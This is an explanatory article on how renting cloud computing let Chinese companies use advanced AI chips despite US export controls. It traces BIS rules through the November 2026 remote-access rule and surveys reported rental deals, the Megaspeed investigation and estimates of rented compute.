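# Cloud access as a loophole in AI chip controls

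## How chip export controls work and why renting fell outside them

Export controls on AI chips are government rules about who may buy and receive the processors used to train and run advanced AI systems. The United States has the most far-reaching controls, aimed mainly at China and administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Cloud computing, the rental of computing power over a network, offers a way round them. A company in Shanghai that cannot legally buy a restricted chip could rent time on the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia or Virginia, and before 19 November 2026 US law seldom prevented it.

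BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and sets detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations apply mostly to items, meaning goods, software and technical know-how. They cover exporting an item from the United States, re-exporting it from one foreign country to another, and transferring it within a foreign country. An in-country transfer is a change in the item's end use or end user. Renting out a chip fits none of these categories well, which causes most of the legal trouble over cloud access.

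### Why regulators chose chips

A government that wants to limit who can build advanced AI can try to restrict what developers need: data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, meaning processing power. Data and algorithms are files that cost almost nothing to copy, and skilled people can change jobs or emigrate. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that customs officers can count, and each can be in only one place at a time. They also come from only a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, so a rule that binds these few companies reaches most of the world's supply.

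A developer also needs a great many chips to train a frontier model. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would be enough to fine-tune a frontier model (adjust an existing one) but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. BIS has reasoned along similar lines. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a revision of its chip rules, it asked the public for technical designs that would stop a controlled chip from working together with large numbers of others. Its example was a set of up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data freely among themselves but at no more than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside. BIS suggested that it could exempt such products, which makes sense only if small groups of chips worry it much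 less than large clusters do.

### How the rules measure computing power

To write a rule about powerful chips, officials need a number for power. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip works on; shorter numbers are less precise and quicker to process. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that became the industry's usual yardstick, performs at most about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

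1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

Multiplying by bit length keeps the choice of number format from distorting the comparison. The H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly half its 8-bit rate, and 990 × 16 is also about 15,800.

To add up different chips, analysts often use the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak speed. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as 2 H100e, and a thousand chips half as fast as an H100 count as 500. Dividing TPP by 15,800, the TPP of one H100, converts it to H100e, so the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 750 "H100 or H200 chips", citing the news site TechCrunch. A weakness of both units is that they ignore memory. The H200 has considerably more memory than the H100 and runs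 some models faster, but both chips count the same because they have the same peak speed.

TPP and H100e both measure a rate. The compute that goes into a model is a total, the rate multiplied by time. A thousand H100s running at peak for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) would perform

1,000 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations

and a real training run would get some fraction of that, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Nothing in the calculation depends on who owns the chips. A developer that rents them for 90 days gets the same total as one that bought them, and then hands them back. An export rule counts hardware when it changes hands, whereas a training run consumes chip-hours.

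### What a cloud customer rents

Cloud providers sell computing power in several forms. The most basic is bare-metal rental, in which the customer gets whole physical servers to itself, with little or no provider software between it and the chips. The provider supplies the building, power, cooling and repairs. More commonly, the provider's software divides its machines into virtual ones, and the customer installs an operating system and programs on those. Both are infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent raw capacity and run their own software on it. When BIS proposed a rule on IaaS providers in January 2024, its definition included the customer's control over operating systems, storage and any deployed applications. The definition was broad and would also have covered services such as proxies and domain name lookup, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to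 Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

At higher levels of service, the customer handles less. With a managed service, the provider also runs the training software, and the customer uploads data, chooses settings and collects a trained model. At the highest level, the customer only sends questions to a finished model and receives answers, and has no reason to know which chip the model runs on.

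In all these arrangements, the provider keeps the chip, and the customer sends data to the data centre and gets results back. For someone training a model, the result is a file of numerical parameters, which customers of the lower layers can normally download and use anywhere. Renting therefore separates use of the chip from possession of it, often across three countries, with the owner in one, the hardware in another and the customer in a third. Tan notes that some uses, such as autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, need the chip on the spot, but he considers cloud access more than sufficient for training frontier models, intelligence analysis and most commercial purposes. If he is right, controls that cover only possession miss most of what worried the regulators.

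### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They added advanced chips, and computers containing them, to the list of controlled items. They also created end-use controls, which require a licence based on how an item will be used. Parallel controls covered the equipment for making advanced chips. BIS gave military reasons, arguing in the 2023 revision that advanced AI models can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance technology, and that China wanted the chips to develop such models. Nvidia could no longer freely sell some of its products to China, including the A100, the predecessor of the H100.

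The October 2023 rule, most of which took effect that November, made two changes that bear on renting. It extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among them), and in Groups D:1 and D:4, except for some close partners of the United States. BIS also began to consider where a buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by taking delivery at a data centre outside China.

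The 2023 rule dealt with Chinese cloud companies that build data centres abroad. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, called those data centres the most concerning route around the controls and considered it closed. The rule did not cover Chinese customers who rented chips in other companies' data centres. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, an early account of the 2022 controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that renting needed no licence and that long rentals let Chinese firms train their systems on chips they could not buy.

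BIS knew of the problem, and in the same 2023 rule it asked for comments on customers who use an IaaS provider to develop large AI models with "potential capabilities of concern", and on how a provider would recognise such customers. GovAI, a research organisation, offered guidance for providers in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* and said its recommendations were technically feasible. CSET, by contrast, advised against controls on US companies that rent to Chinese entities, partly because it thought few such entities were looking for restricted chips at US providers. It made that judgement on the condition that the gap in computing performance between China and the rest of the world stayed relatively small.

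### The advice of 2009

BIS set out its position on renting more than thirteen years before the chip controls. Asked how the EAR applied to "grid" and "cloud" computing, BIS (2009) replied with an advisory opinion, a document in which the agency explains how it interprets the regulations for a given set of facts. It wrote that providing computational capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider also sent the customer non-public software or manuals, that delivery could be an export, but the computing itself would still not be one.

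The enquirer asked whether a provider becomes the exporter of data that a customer produces on its machines. BIS thought it does not, because the customer gets the main benefit from sending the data out of the country and is therefore the principal party in the transaction. But the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States, so by the letter's reasoning neither party is the exporter when the customer is abroad and the provider is not acting as its agent. A 2023 CSET analysis of how export controls might reach the cloud instead summarised the letter as BIS treating the customer as the exporter. BIS's view that the service lies outside the EAR also meant that a provider need not ask about its customers' nationality.

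Two limits to the advice matter for AI chips. The first is that the EAR restrict some activities of "US persons" (citizens and permanent residents anywhere, US companies, and anyone in the United States) even when no controlled item is involved. A provider needed a licence if it knew its service would directly assist a missile programme in certain countries, or a chemical or biological weapons programme anywhere. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability that the service would do so.

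The other limit concerns hardware. Exporters could send some computers abroad without an individual licence, under an exception called APP, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria got no physical or computational access to them. BIS held that this condition stays with an exported computer even when its new owner uses it to provide a service that the EAR do not cover. So as early as 2009 the agency accepted that it could restrict remote use by attaching terms to a shipment. It then made an allowance for clouds that run a customer's work on many machines at once, where nobody can tell which machines are used, because the condition would otherwise apply to machines that had never been subject to it. That allowance depends on how clouds worked in 2009, and it is hard to see why it should extend to a developer that rents a block of identified servers for months,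 as with bare metal.

Two later opinions built on the letter. In January 2011, BIS concluded that a cloud provider does not need export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data, again because the provider is not the exporter. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers customers who use a program on a US server without downloading it. They send data in and get processed data back, so no software leaves the country, although BIS acknowledged that technology might. The same reasoning applies to much of the upper layers of the cloud, where customers use software without holding a copy.

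A 2016 rule shows how closely BIS tied exports to the movement of items. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a company may store controlled technical data on foreign servers without exporting it, if it encrypts the data properly and meets some other conditions. The export happens when the company gives a person abroad the password or the key. Giving someone access to data can therefore be the regulated act, because the recipient obtains the data, whereas a customer who receives a login for a chip does not obtain the chip.

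The 2009 position is a reasonable reading of regulations about items, but it carried more weight than a letter on particular facts should have. The enquirer had described customers who store data or run "pre-determined programs", and BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. Today's AI developers run their own code on thousands of processors. Latham & Watkins points out that BIS never intended the opinions as a complete set of rules for cloud computing. Still, BIS did not withdraw them when it imposed the chip controls, and providers had good reason to keep relying on them.

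According to CSET, the EAR's controls on items, end uses and end users applied only to goods, software and technology, so only the restrictions on US persons could reach a cloud service. BIS could arguably have widened those restrictions to cover any service that gives users in China access to advanced chips, but CSET doubted that this would achieve much. Foreign providers could take Americans off their China sales teams, and because no rule required providers to find out where their customers were, few would have the knowledge required for liability.

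### Chips abroad and chips at home

"The cloud loophole" is really a name for two gaps, and the law treats them differently.

Chips in third countries, such as those in a Malaysian data centre that rents to a Chinese firm, arrived there through an export or re-export, which gave BIS a chance to set terms. Tan holds that BIS could have restricted remote use through licence conditions and had not historically done so, probably because officials did not regard remote access as an imminent threat. However, BIS can attach such conditions only where a licence is required. Before November 2026, shipments to several of the places where data centres were multiplying did not ordinarily require one if the buyer had no parent in a D:5 country. The new rule had to add a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS would therefore have had to require licences for such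 destinations before it could use licence conditions to restrict renting.

Chips inside the United States are harder to control because nobody exported them. A sale to a company operating in the country is domestic even when the company has a foreign parent, and the 2023 headquarters test does not help because it also depends on an export. CSET gave the example of Alibaba Cloud, which could lawfully buy controlled chips for a data centre in Virginia and then rent them to users in China. With no shipment to attach conditions to, BIS could use only the restrictions on US persons unless Congress changed the law. One such bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in January 2026 and would bring remote access itself under ECRA.

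Tan finds solid evidence that Chinese firms rent in third countries and much less that they rent inside the United States, though he thinks they probably do both. He suggests, as a reasonable guess, that they prefer to avoid American data centres because the US government can more easily gather intelligence on its own territory. If he is right, that preference could change, and he expects that a rule covering only foreign data centres would lead some Chinese customers to consider American ones.

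### The attempts of 2025

The Biden administration tried a much broader approach a week before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule, released on 13 January 2025, created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). The rule sorted countries into tiers, which Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) lists as 18 exempt allies, including the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea; about 120 countries with capped imports; and a group of adversaries, including China, that could get no chips. The rule also put controls on the parameters of the most advanced closed AI models.

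The rule would have affected renting mostly indirectly. A cap on the number of chips in a country also limits how many customers can rent there, whoever they are. By requiring licences everywhere, the rule would also have let BIS attach conditions to them. Tan still considers it only a limited step towards restricting cloud access.

The Diffusion Rule was never tested in practice. It took effect on publication, but BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of it. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the requirements due to start on 15 May and promised a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The replacement took eighteen months, and until then the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations but was not enforced.

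In the same month BIS offered something narrower. In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) warned that a licence might be necessary when chips serve to train AI models for parties with headquarters in China, another D:5 country or Macau. It described three situations:

- An exporter ships chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them for such training.
- A provider already has the chips, and they go over to such training. BIS presented this as a possible in-country transfer.
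- A US person supports the training or performs a service that may assist it.

In all of these cases, a licence is required only when there is knowledge that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider that helped a Chinese retailer train a shopping assistant therefore faced little risk under the statement. The statement also dealt only with training, so it did not cover customers who rented chips to run a finished model.

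BIS called the statement an update to its earlier advisory opinions and did not withdraw them. Much of it is consistent with what the agency told providers in 2009, that knowingly helping a weapons programme could require a licence. The bigger change is the idea of an in-country transfer. If a change of use counts as a transfer, a chip can become subject to a new licence requirement without being moved. BIS did not explain who receives the chip when the provider keeps it, and a provider might well have begun its defence with that question. BIS also warned that it could place foreign companies that supported such training on the Entity List, its register of parties to whom exports need a licence, even if they had broken no rule. This would be a severe penalty for a data-centre operator that depends on American chips.

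How far the guidance changed the law is debatable. A year later, Tan still described Chinese firms' rentals as perfectly legal, both in third countries and in the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) called the position on third countries "less settled". The two descriptions are compatible if Tan meant rentals for ordinary commercial work. Before November 2026, a provider could generally rent chips to a Chinese company for such work, but took a legal risk once it had reason to suspect a military purpose.

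Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new BIS rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, the other D:5 countries or Macau.

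## The forms of remote access and the documented deals

Remote access means using a chip over a network without possessing it or being where it is. BIS used the term in the title of its November 2026 rule but did not define it there. WilmerHale takes it to mean using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting it, without receiving any hardware, software or technology.

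Whether someone has remote access depends more on who possesses the chips than on the user's distance from them. Suppose an engineer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Malaysia. If a subsidiary of her employer keeps the server, her company possesses the chips and is using them from afar. If an unrelated Malaysian firm keeps the server and could cut her off, she has remote access. She may not notice any difference, but before 19 November 2026 the server's exporter needed a licence in the first case and generally did not in the second.

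### Renting, smuggling, owning and querying

A Chinese company could get the benefit of a restricted chip in at least four ways. The last column gives each one's status under US export rules before 19 November 2026.

| Arrangement | Who possesses the chip | Where it is | Position before 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | The Chinese company, or someone acting for it | Usually China | Unlawful |
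| Owning through a foreign subsidiary | The subsidiary | A third country | Licence required since 17 November 2023 |
| Remote access | An independent provider | A third country or the United States | Generally lawful, though BIS now disputes some cases |
| Querying someone else's finished model | The model's owner or its cloud provider | Anywhere outside the customer's hands | Generally lawful |

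Smuggling moves the chip itself to a place or buyer that the rules exclude. In a case US prosecutors outlined in 2026, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro allegedly worked with a Southeast Asian company and a series of brokers to divert servers containing Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who identified the company as a Bangkok firm. They said it was suspected of helping to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, and that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several end customers. There is better evidence that Alibaba rents chips in Malaysia, but that evidence does not bear on the suspected smuggling.

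BIS's enforcement staff drew the same distinction in August 2026, when they began to review how Chinese AI companies get access to Nvidia hardware. They started one list of countries whose black markets supply chips to China and another of countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, calls the second list unusual for enforcement staff because remote use was not illegal at the time.

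BIS had already restricted owning chips abroad through a 2023 licence requirement based on where a buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved part of this requirement to another section of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the new parts of that rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS said in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that it had not (Crowell & Moring, 2026). A supplier would therefore ordinarily have needed a licence to sell even one H100 to a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary, but the subsidiary could rent a thousand of them from a Malaysian provider.

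Remote access can also be a concern when the chips are lawfully in China. In January 2026, BIS set terms for licensed sales of some advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including a condition that the recipient screen its customers and prevent remote access by unauthorised parties (Federal Register, 2026). Without this condition, a buyer that BIS had approved could rent the chips to one that BIS had refused. BIS was therefore willing to restrict remote use through licence terms ten months before the new rule, at least for chips going to China itself.

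A customer that queries a finished model gets even less than a tenant does. It receives answers from a model that another company trained, and cannot use the chips to train its own. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarises BIS's older advice on software that customers use but do not download, under which no export took place.

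The line between renting chips and buying a model's output has been less clear since 19 November 2026. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS explains that a data centre may be serving a Chinese company even if its direct customer is not Chinese. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the examples of a customer that trains what BIS now calls super intelligence models for the Chinese company, or provides it with such models. So if a Malaysian firm rents chips and sells a finished model to users in Shanghai, the data centre it rents from could fall under the rule.

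### The reported deals

The rental described in the most detail is by INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. The Wall Street Journal traced the chips it rents in November 2025. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, and Aivres sold 32 racks of servers to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, according to PC Gamer's summary of the investigation. Indosat bought the racks after securing INF Tech as a customer. Inspur, a Chinese company that Washington put on a trade blacklist in 2023 over alleged military supercomputing work, owns a third of Aivres's parent.

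Tom's Hardware reports that a company in Jakarta operates the chips, and Tan also places them in an Indonesian data centre. PC Gamer's statement that they "made their way to China" therefore seems to be a mistake. Lawyers called the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware.

Each of the 32 racks holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which makes 2,304. With the figure of 2,592,000 TPP a rack from National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the total comes to

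32 × 2,592,000 ≈ 82.9 million TPP ≈ 5,250 H100e

or about seven times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. A deal that Tan considers far too small for training a frontier model would thus be well within the rule's reach today.

The rental by Tencent, the Chinese internet company, is larger, and its details are less certain. Datasection, a Japanese provider, announced deals for 15,000 Blackwell chips for data centres in Osaka and Sydney. It said they would serve one of the world's largest cloud providers, which it has not named. The Financial Times reported that a single customer had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for "a significant portion" of the chips. People familiar with the arrangement identified the customer as Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party, according to the passage that Wccftech quotes. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s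 Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* reports that a person who had learned of the connection through business contacts in Japan also named Tencent to Barron's. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, told Barron's "I don't say yes; I don't say no" about the connection, according to Asianet Newsable.

Tan attributes all 15,000 chips to Tencent and describes them as B200s, a Blackwell model, but the Financial Times's wording supports a smaller share. It is also doubtful that the chips are all B200s, since Lee and Chen, in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*, report that Datasection ordered 10,000 of the faster B300s for Sydney. If all 15,000 were B200s, at 36,000 TPP each, Datasection's fleet would amount to about 34,000 H100e, but Tencent's share of it is unknown.

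The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, on an even bigger plan. They would install 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, equivalent to roughly 82,000 H100e, at a cost of about $2.5 billion. Aolani was to buy the hardware from Aivres, the company that had supplied Indosat. W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) describes ByteDance as already deploying the chips, but it includes a comment from Aolani that it was then operating hardware worth about $100 million. That is 4 per cent of the reported value, so most of the deal was still a plan.

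ByteDance's dealings with the American company Oracle are much less well documented. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the Diffusion Rule, the industry analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance "a top customer at Oracle, Google, and several other clouds". He also thought some of the capacity Microsoft and Oracle were adding in Malaysia was probably for ByteDance and other clients. Patel follows the industry closely and the claim is plausible, but he gave no chip numbers, prices or contract details. If he is right, Chinese companies have been renting from large US providers as well as from small Asian ones.

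Alibaba uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia that belong to Megaspeed, a Singaporean provider. It deals with Megaspeed through a Singapore shell company controlled by a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns. The Next Web attributes this to documents that Bloomberg reviewed, and adds that the companies declined to comment or did not respond. It does not give the number of chips or the price.

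Before November 2026, Alibaba could generally have rented the chips in its own name, so it did not need the shell to make the deal lawful. Chinese customers seem to have used intermediaries mainly for discretion, since the companies that buy chips to rent out rarely name their Chinese clients, even when the rentals are legal.

The accusation against Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, has weaker support. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026, a senior White House official accused it in a post of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using the same chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. According to Bloomberg, the official had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department. The accusation also combines two things that the law treated differently. Smuggling the chips or obtaining them by deceit would have been an offence regardless of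 who used them afterwards, but if a Thai company had imported them lawfully, Moonshot could generally have rented them. Without the Thai party's name, it is impossible to tell which of these the official meant.

Tan counts at least eleven Chinese state-linked entities that also sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. He doesn't show whether they obtained it, and he gives no contracts or chip numbers. His count still suggests that demand extends beyond commercial developers, which matters because BIS's warnings before November 2026 were about weapons and military intelligence.

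### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed has attracted more official attention than any other provider. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 it took its present name, and all its shares went to Huang Le Ltd, a company in the British Virgin Islands. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. By November 2023 she was no longer listed as a director, and the shares had passed to an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). Singapore's government has nevertheless described her as one of the company's key controllers at the time of its investigation.

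The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had committed about $2 billion to Nvidia products, which went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, a Vietnamese summary of that report, explains that serving Chinese customers remotely from those sites was not necessarily illegal, but could have been if someone had shipped the chips on a Chinese company's behalf. Officials were also looking into whether some chips had gone on to China. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* instead gives $2 billion as the value of chips that Megaspeed allegedly helped to move into China, which is a far more serious claim.

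According to MEXC, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's imports did not appear to match the hardware in its known data centres. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could sites that nobody outside the company had identified. MEXC adds that US investigators were asking whether Megaspeed, which is registered in Singapore, was in practice a Chinese company. If it was, its purchases would have needed licences even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

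Megaspeed could therefore have broken US law by diverting chips, concealing a Chinese parent or buying for a Chinese company, even if the renting itself was legal.

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singapore police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. These details come from a joint statement by the two departments in November 2026, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. The departments released the statement on the day BIS issued the remote-access rule, a few days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang.

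The "no sell" listing may not have stopped the supply. According to Tom's Hardware, the New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship.

Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and lawful and denies that there is evidence of illicit transfers. In November 2026 it said that Alice Huang had left in August 2025 and that it had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Nvidia told the New York Times in 2025 that its staff had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign of chips going to China, and that the company had no Chinese shareholders. Singapore began investigating in February 2025 whether someone had made false declarations about servers bound for Malaysia. It found insufficient evidence of a crime by Huang, although it suspected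 her of giving inaccurate information to play down her role. Malaysia is investigating whether anyone re-exported the chips. When the rule came out, no authority had established that Megaspeed had broken US rules, according to Știrile ProTV's *Compania Megaspeed susține că Alice Huang, aflată în centrul scandalului Nvidia*.

### When renting resembles owning

A customer that rents eight chips for a weekend plainly does not own them, but it is less clear whether a customer that rents a provider's entire stock for most of the chips' working life should count as their owner.

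In the preamble to the 2026 rule, BIS asserts that its 2023 licence requirement already covered some remote access. That requirement applied to chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. According to BIS, this always included chips that a Chinese company purchased, directly or indirectly, and cases where such a company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight report that BIS expects companies in violation to disclose it voluntarily.

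BIS's position on remote users is hard to reconcile with what it wrote at the time. In the October 2023 rule that introduced the words "for an entity", BIS also wrote that it was still considering how to respond to renting, as Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* recounts. If BIS had just restricted rentals to majority tenants, it would surely have mentioned it there. National Law Review treats the new reading as a retroactive prohibition, with some sarcasm. BIS's position on purchasers is stronger, because a company that buys through a front is still a purchaser.

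The INF Tech deal is a good test of the distinction between remote access and indirect purchase, since Indosat bought the chips only once it had a tenant. INF Tech's demand prompted the purchase, but that does not make INF Tech the purchaser. It matters more who put up the money, who chose the hardware and who would bear the loss if INF Tech stopped paying. The deal was remote access if Indosat used its own money and could rent the racks to someone else, but "indirect purchaser" would be a fair description of INF Tech if it financed the order and Indosat merely signed for it.

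Long contracts for a whole site are harder to classify. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. If a chip is worth running for about six years, such a contract uses up nearly all of its value and leaves the provider with a machine that few people want. US accounting standards treat a lease as a financed purchase if, for example, it covers most of the asset's remaining economic life or the payments add up to nearly all of the asset's value.

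Datasection's published prices allow a rough version of the payment test. In May 2026 it agreed to pay $325 million for servers with 5,080 B300s, according to W.Media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. That is about $64,000 a chip, so all 15,000 chips would cost about $960 million. Its largest customer has reportedly committed more than $1.2 billion for only part of them. A commitment of that size would cover much of the purchase price, but it does not prove that the customer is buying the hardware in instalments, because rent also has to pay for electricity, buildings and staff.

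Datasection also depends heavily on that customer. Almost all of its AI infrastructure revenue in the financial year to March 2026, 30.5 billion yen, came through one intermediary, NauNau Japan. A provider in that position can hardly refuse its customer anything. But dependence does not amount to legal control, just as a factory that sells everything to one supermarket chain still belongs to its owners. That would change if the customer could appoint the managers or take over the servers in a default.

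BIS's 50 per cent test measures the customer's share of a site's computing power, so it can miss large customers at large sites. A Chinese tenant with 510 of a site's 1,000 chips would exceed the threshold, but one with 2,000 of 20,000 would hold only 10 per cent, despite having about four times the compute. The November 2026 rule avoids this problem by adding an absolute threshold. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers access through an intermediary and providers whose customers change after the chips have arrived. A data centre that opened with a mixture of tenants and gradually came to serve a single Chinese one could therefore now need a licence without having imported anything new.

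For training a model, a long lease of a whole site is nearly as good as ownership, but the difference still matters to governments because the provider can end the service if the law requires it. Indosat could quickly disconnect INF Tech, whereas nobody outside China could disconnect a smuggled rack in Shanghai. INF Tech would keep any models it had already trained and downloaded.

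## How much computing power is rented

The reported deals with INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance add up to about 121,000 H100e, but only if Tencent has all of Datasection's fleet and ByteDance's plan for Malaysia goes ahead in full. Analysts' estimates of all the computing power Chinese companies rent are much higher, mostly between 670,000 and 1.2 million H100e. The analysts worked from chip sales, news reports and a fair amount of guesswork, without access to providers' customer records.

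### Bounds from sales and from reported deals

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to set upper and lower bounds on the amount. For the upper bound, she started with an estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold or deployed from 2022 to the end of 2025 total about 20 million H100e. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services left about 16 million. She then subtracted the capacity that cloud providers set aside for American frontier labs, leaving about 11 million. In this step she included data centres that opened as late as May 2026, because new chips need three to six months of testing before use. Adjusting for the customers that Epoch AI groups as "Other" left about 9 million H100e available to rent.

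That figure is an upper bound on what customers of any nationality could rent, and the real amount is probably lower. Cloud companies use many of their chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a figure that subtracts only the labs' share still includes the compute Google and Microsoft need for their ordinary products. Google alone owns about 5 million H100e. King herself calls the upper bound outsized compared with what journalists have reported.

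Her lower bound, 670,000 H100e, comes from those journalists' reports of Chinese rentals. She thinks the true figure is probably close to that if the reports are accurate. But reports of deals often describe chips that haven't been installed yet, and King writes of capacity in Malaysia that China "is renting, or will be renting". A strict lower bound for a given date would count only chips running then.

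The three deals above also make up less than a fifth of the 670,000, so most of it must come from larger, less documented deals. ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Southeast Asia is the obvious candidate. It could eventually reach about 250,000 Nvidia B300 chips or their equivalent, which would be more than 600,000 H100e. An estimate that includes a cluster this large depends heavily on how much of the cluster is finished.

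### A simulation, and a check from the demand side

Aqib Zakaria instead used a Monte Carlo simulation in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026). In this method, the analyst gives each unknown quantity a range of likely values. A computer then picks a random value from each range and adds them up, repeating this many thousands of times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the answer is, given those ranges.

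Zakaria built his estimate from the clusters that serve particular Chinese companies abroad. The biggest variable was the ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. He added ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and a narrow range for INF Tech, whose chip count is known. He also added ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and other reports. He then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters. The median was about 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

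The multiplier has to be a guess, and the range reflects Zakaria's judgement more than any measurement. In his parallel simulation of chip smuggling, a single piece of news, the Super Micro allegations, raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000. The rental estimate is probably at least as sensitive to news, since he calls it "the mother of all uncertainties". King cites his result as similar to hers, but both relied on press reports, probably many of the same ones, so their agreement adds less confidence than agreement between two independent estimates would.

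Zakaria also estimated China's other sources of compute:

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented chips | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

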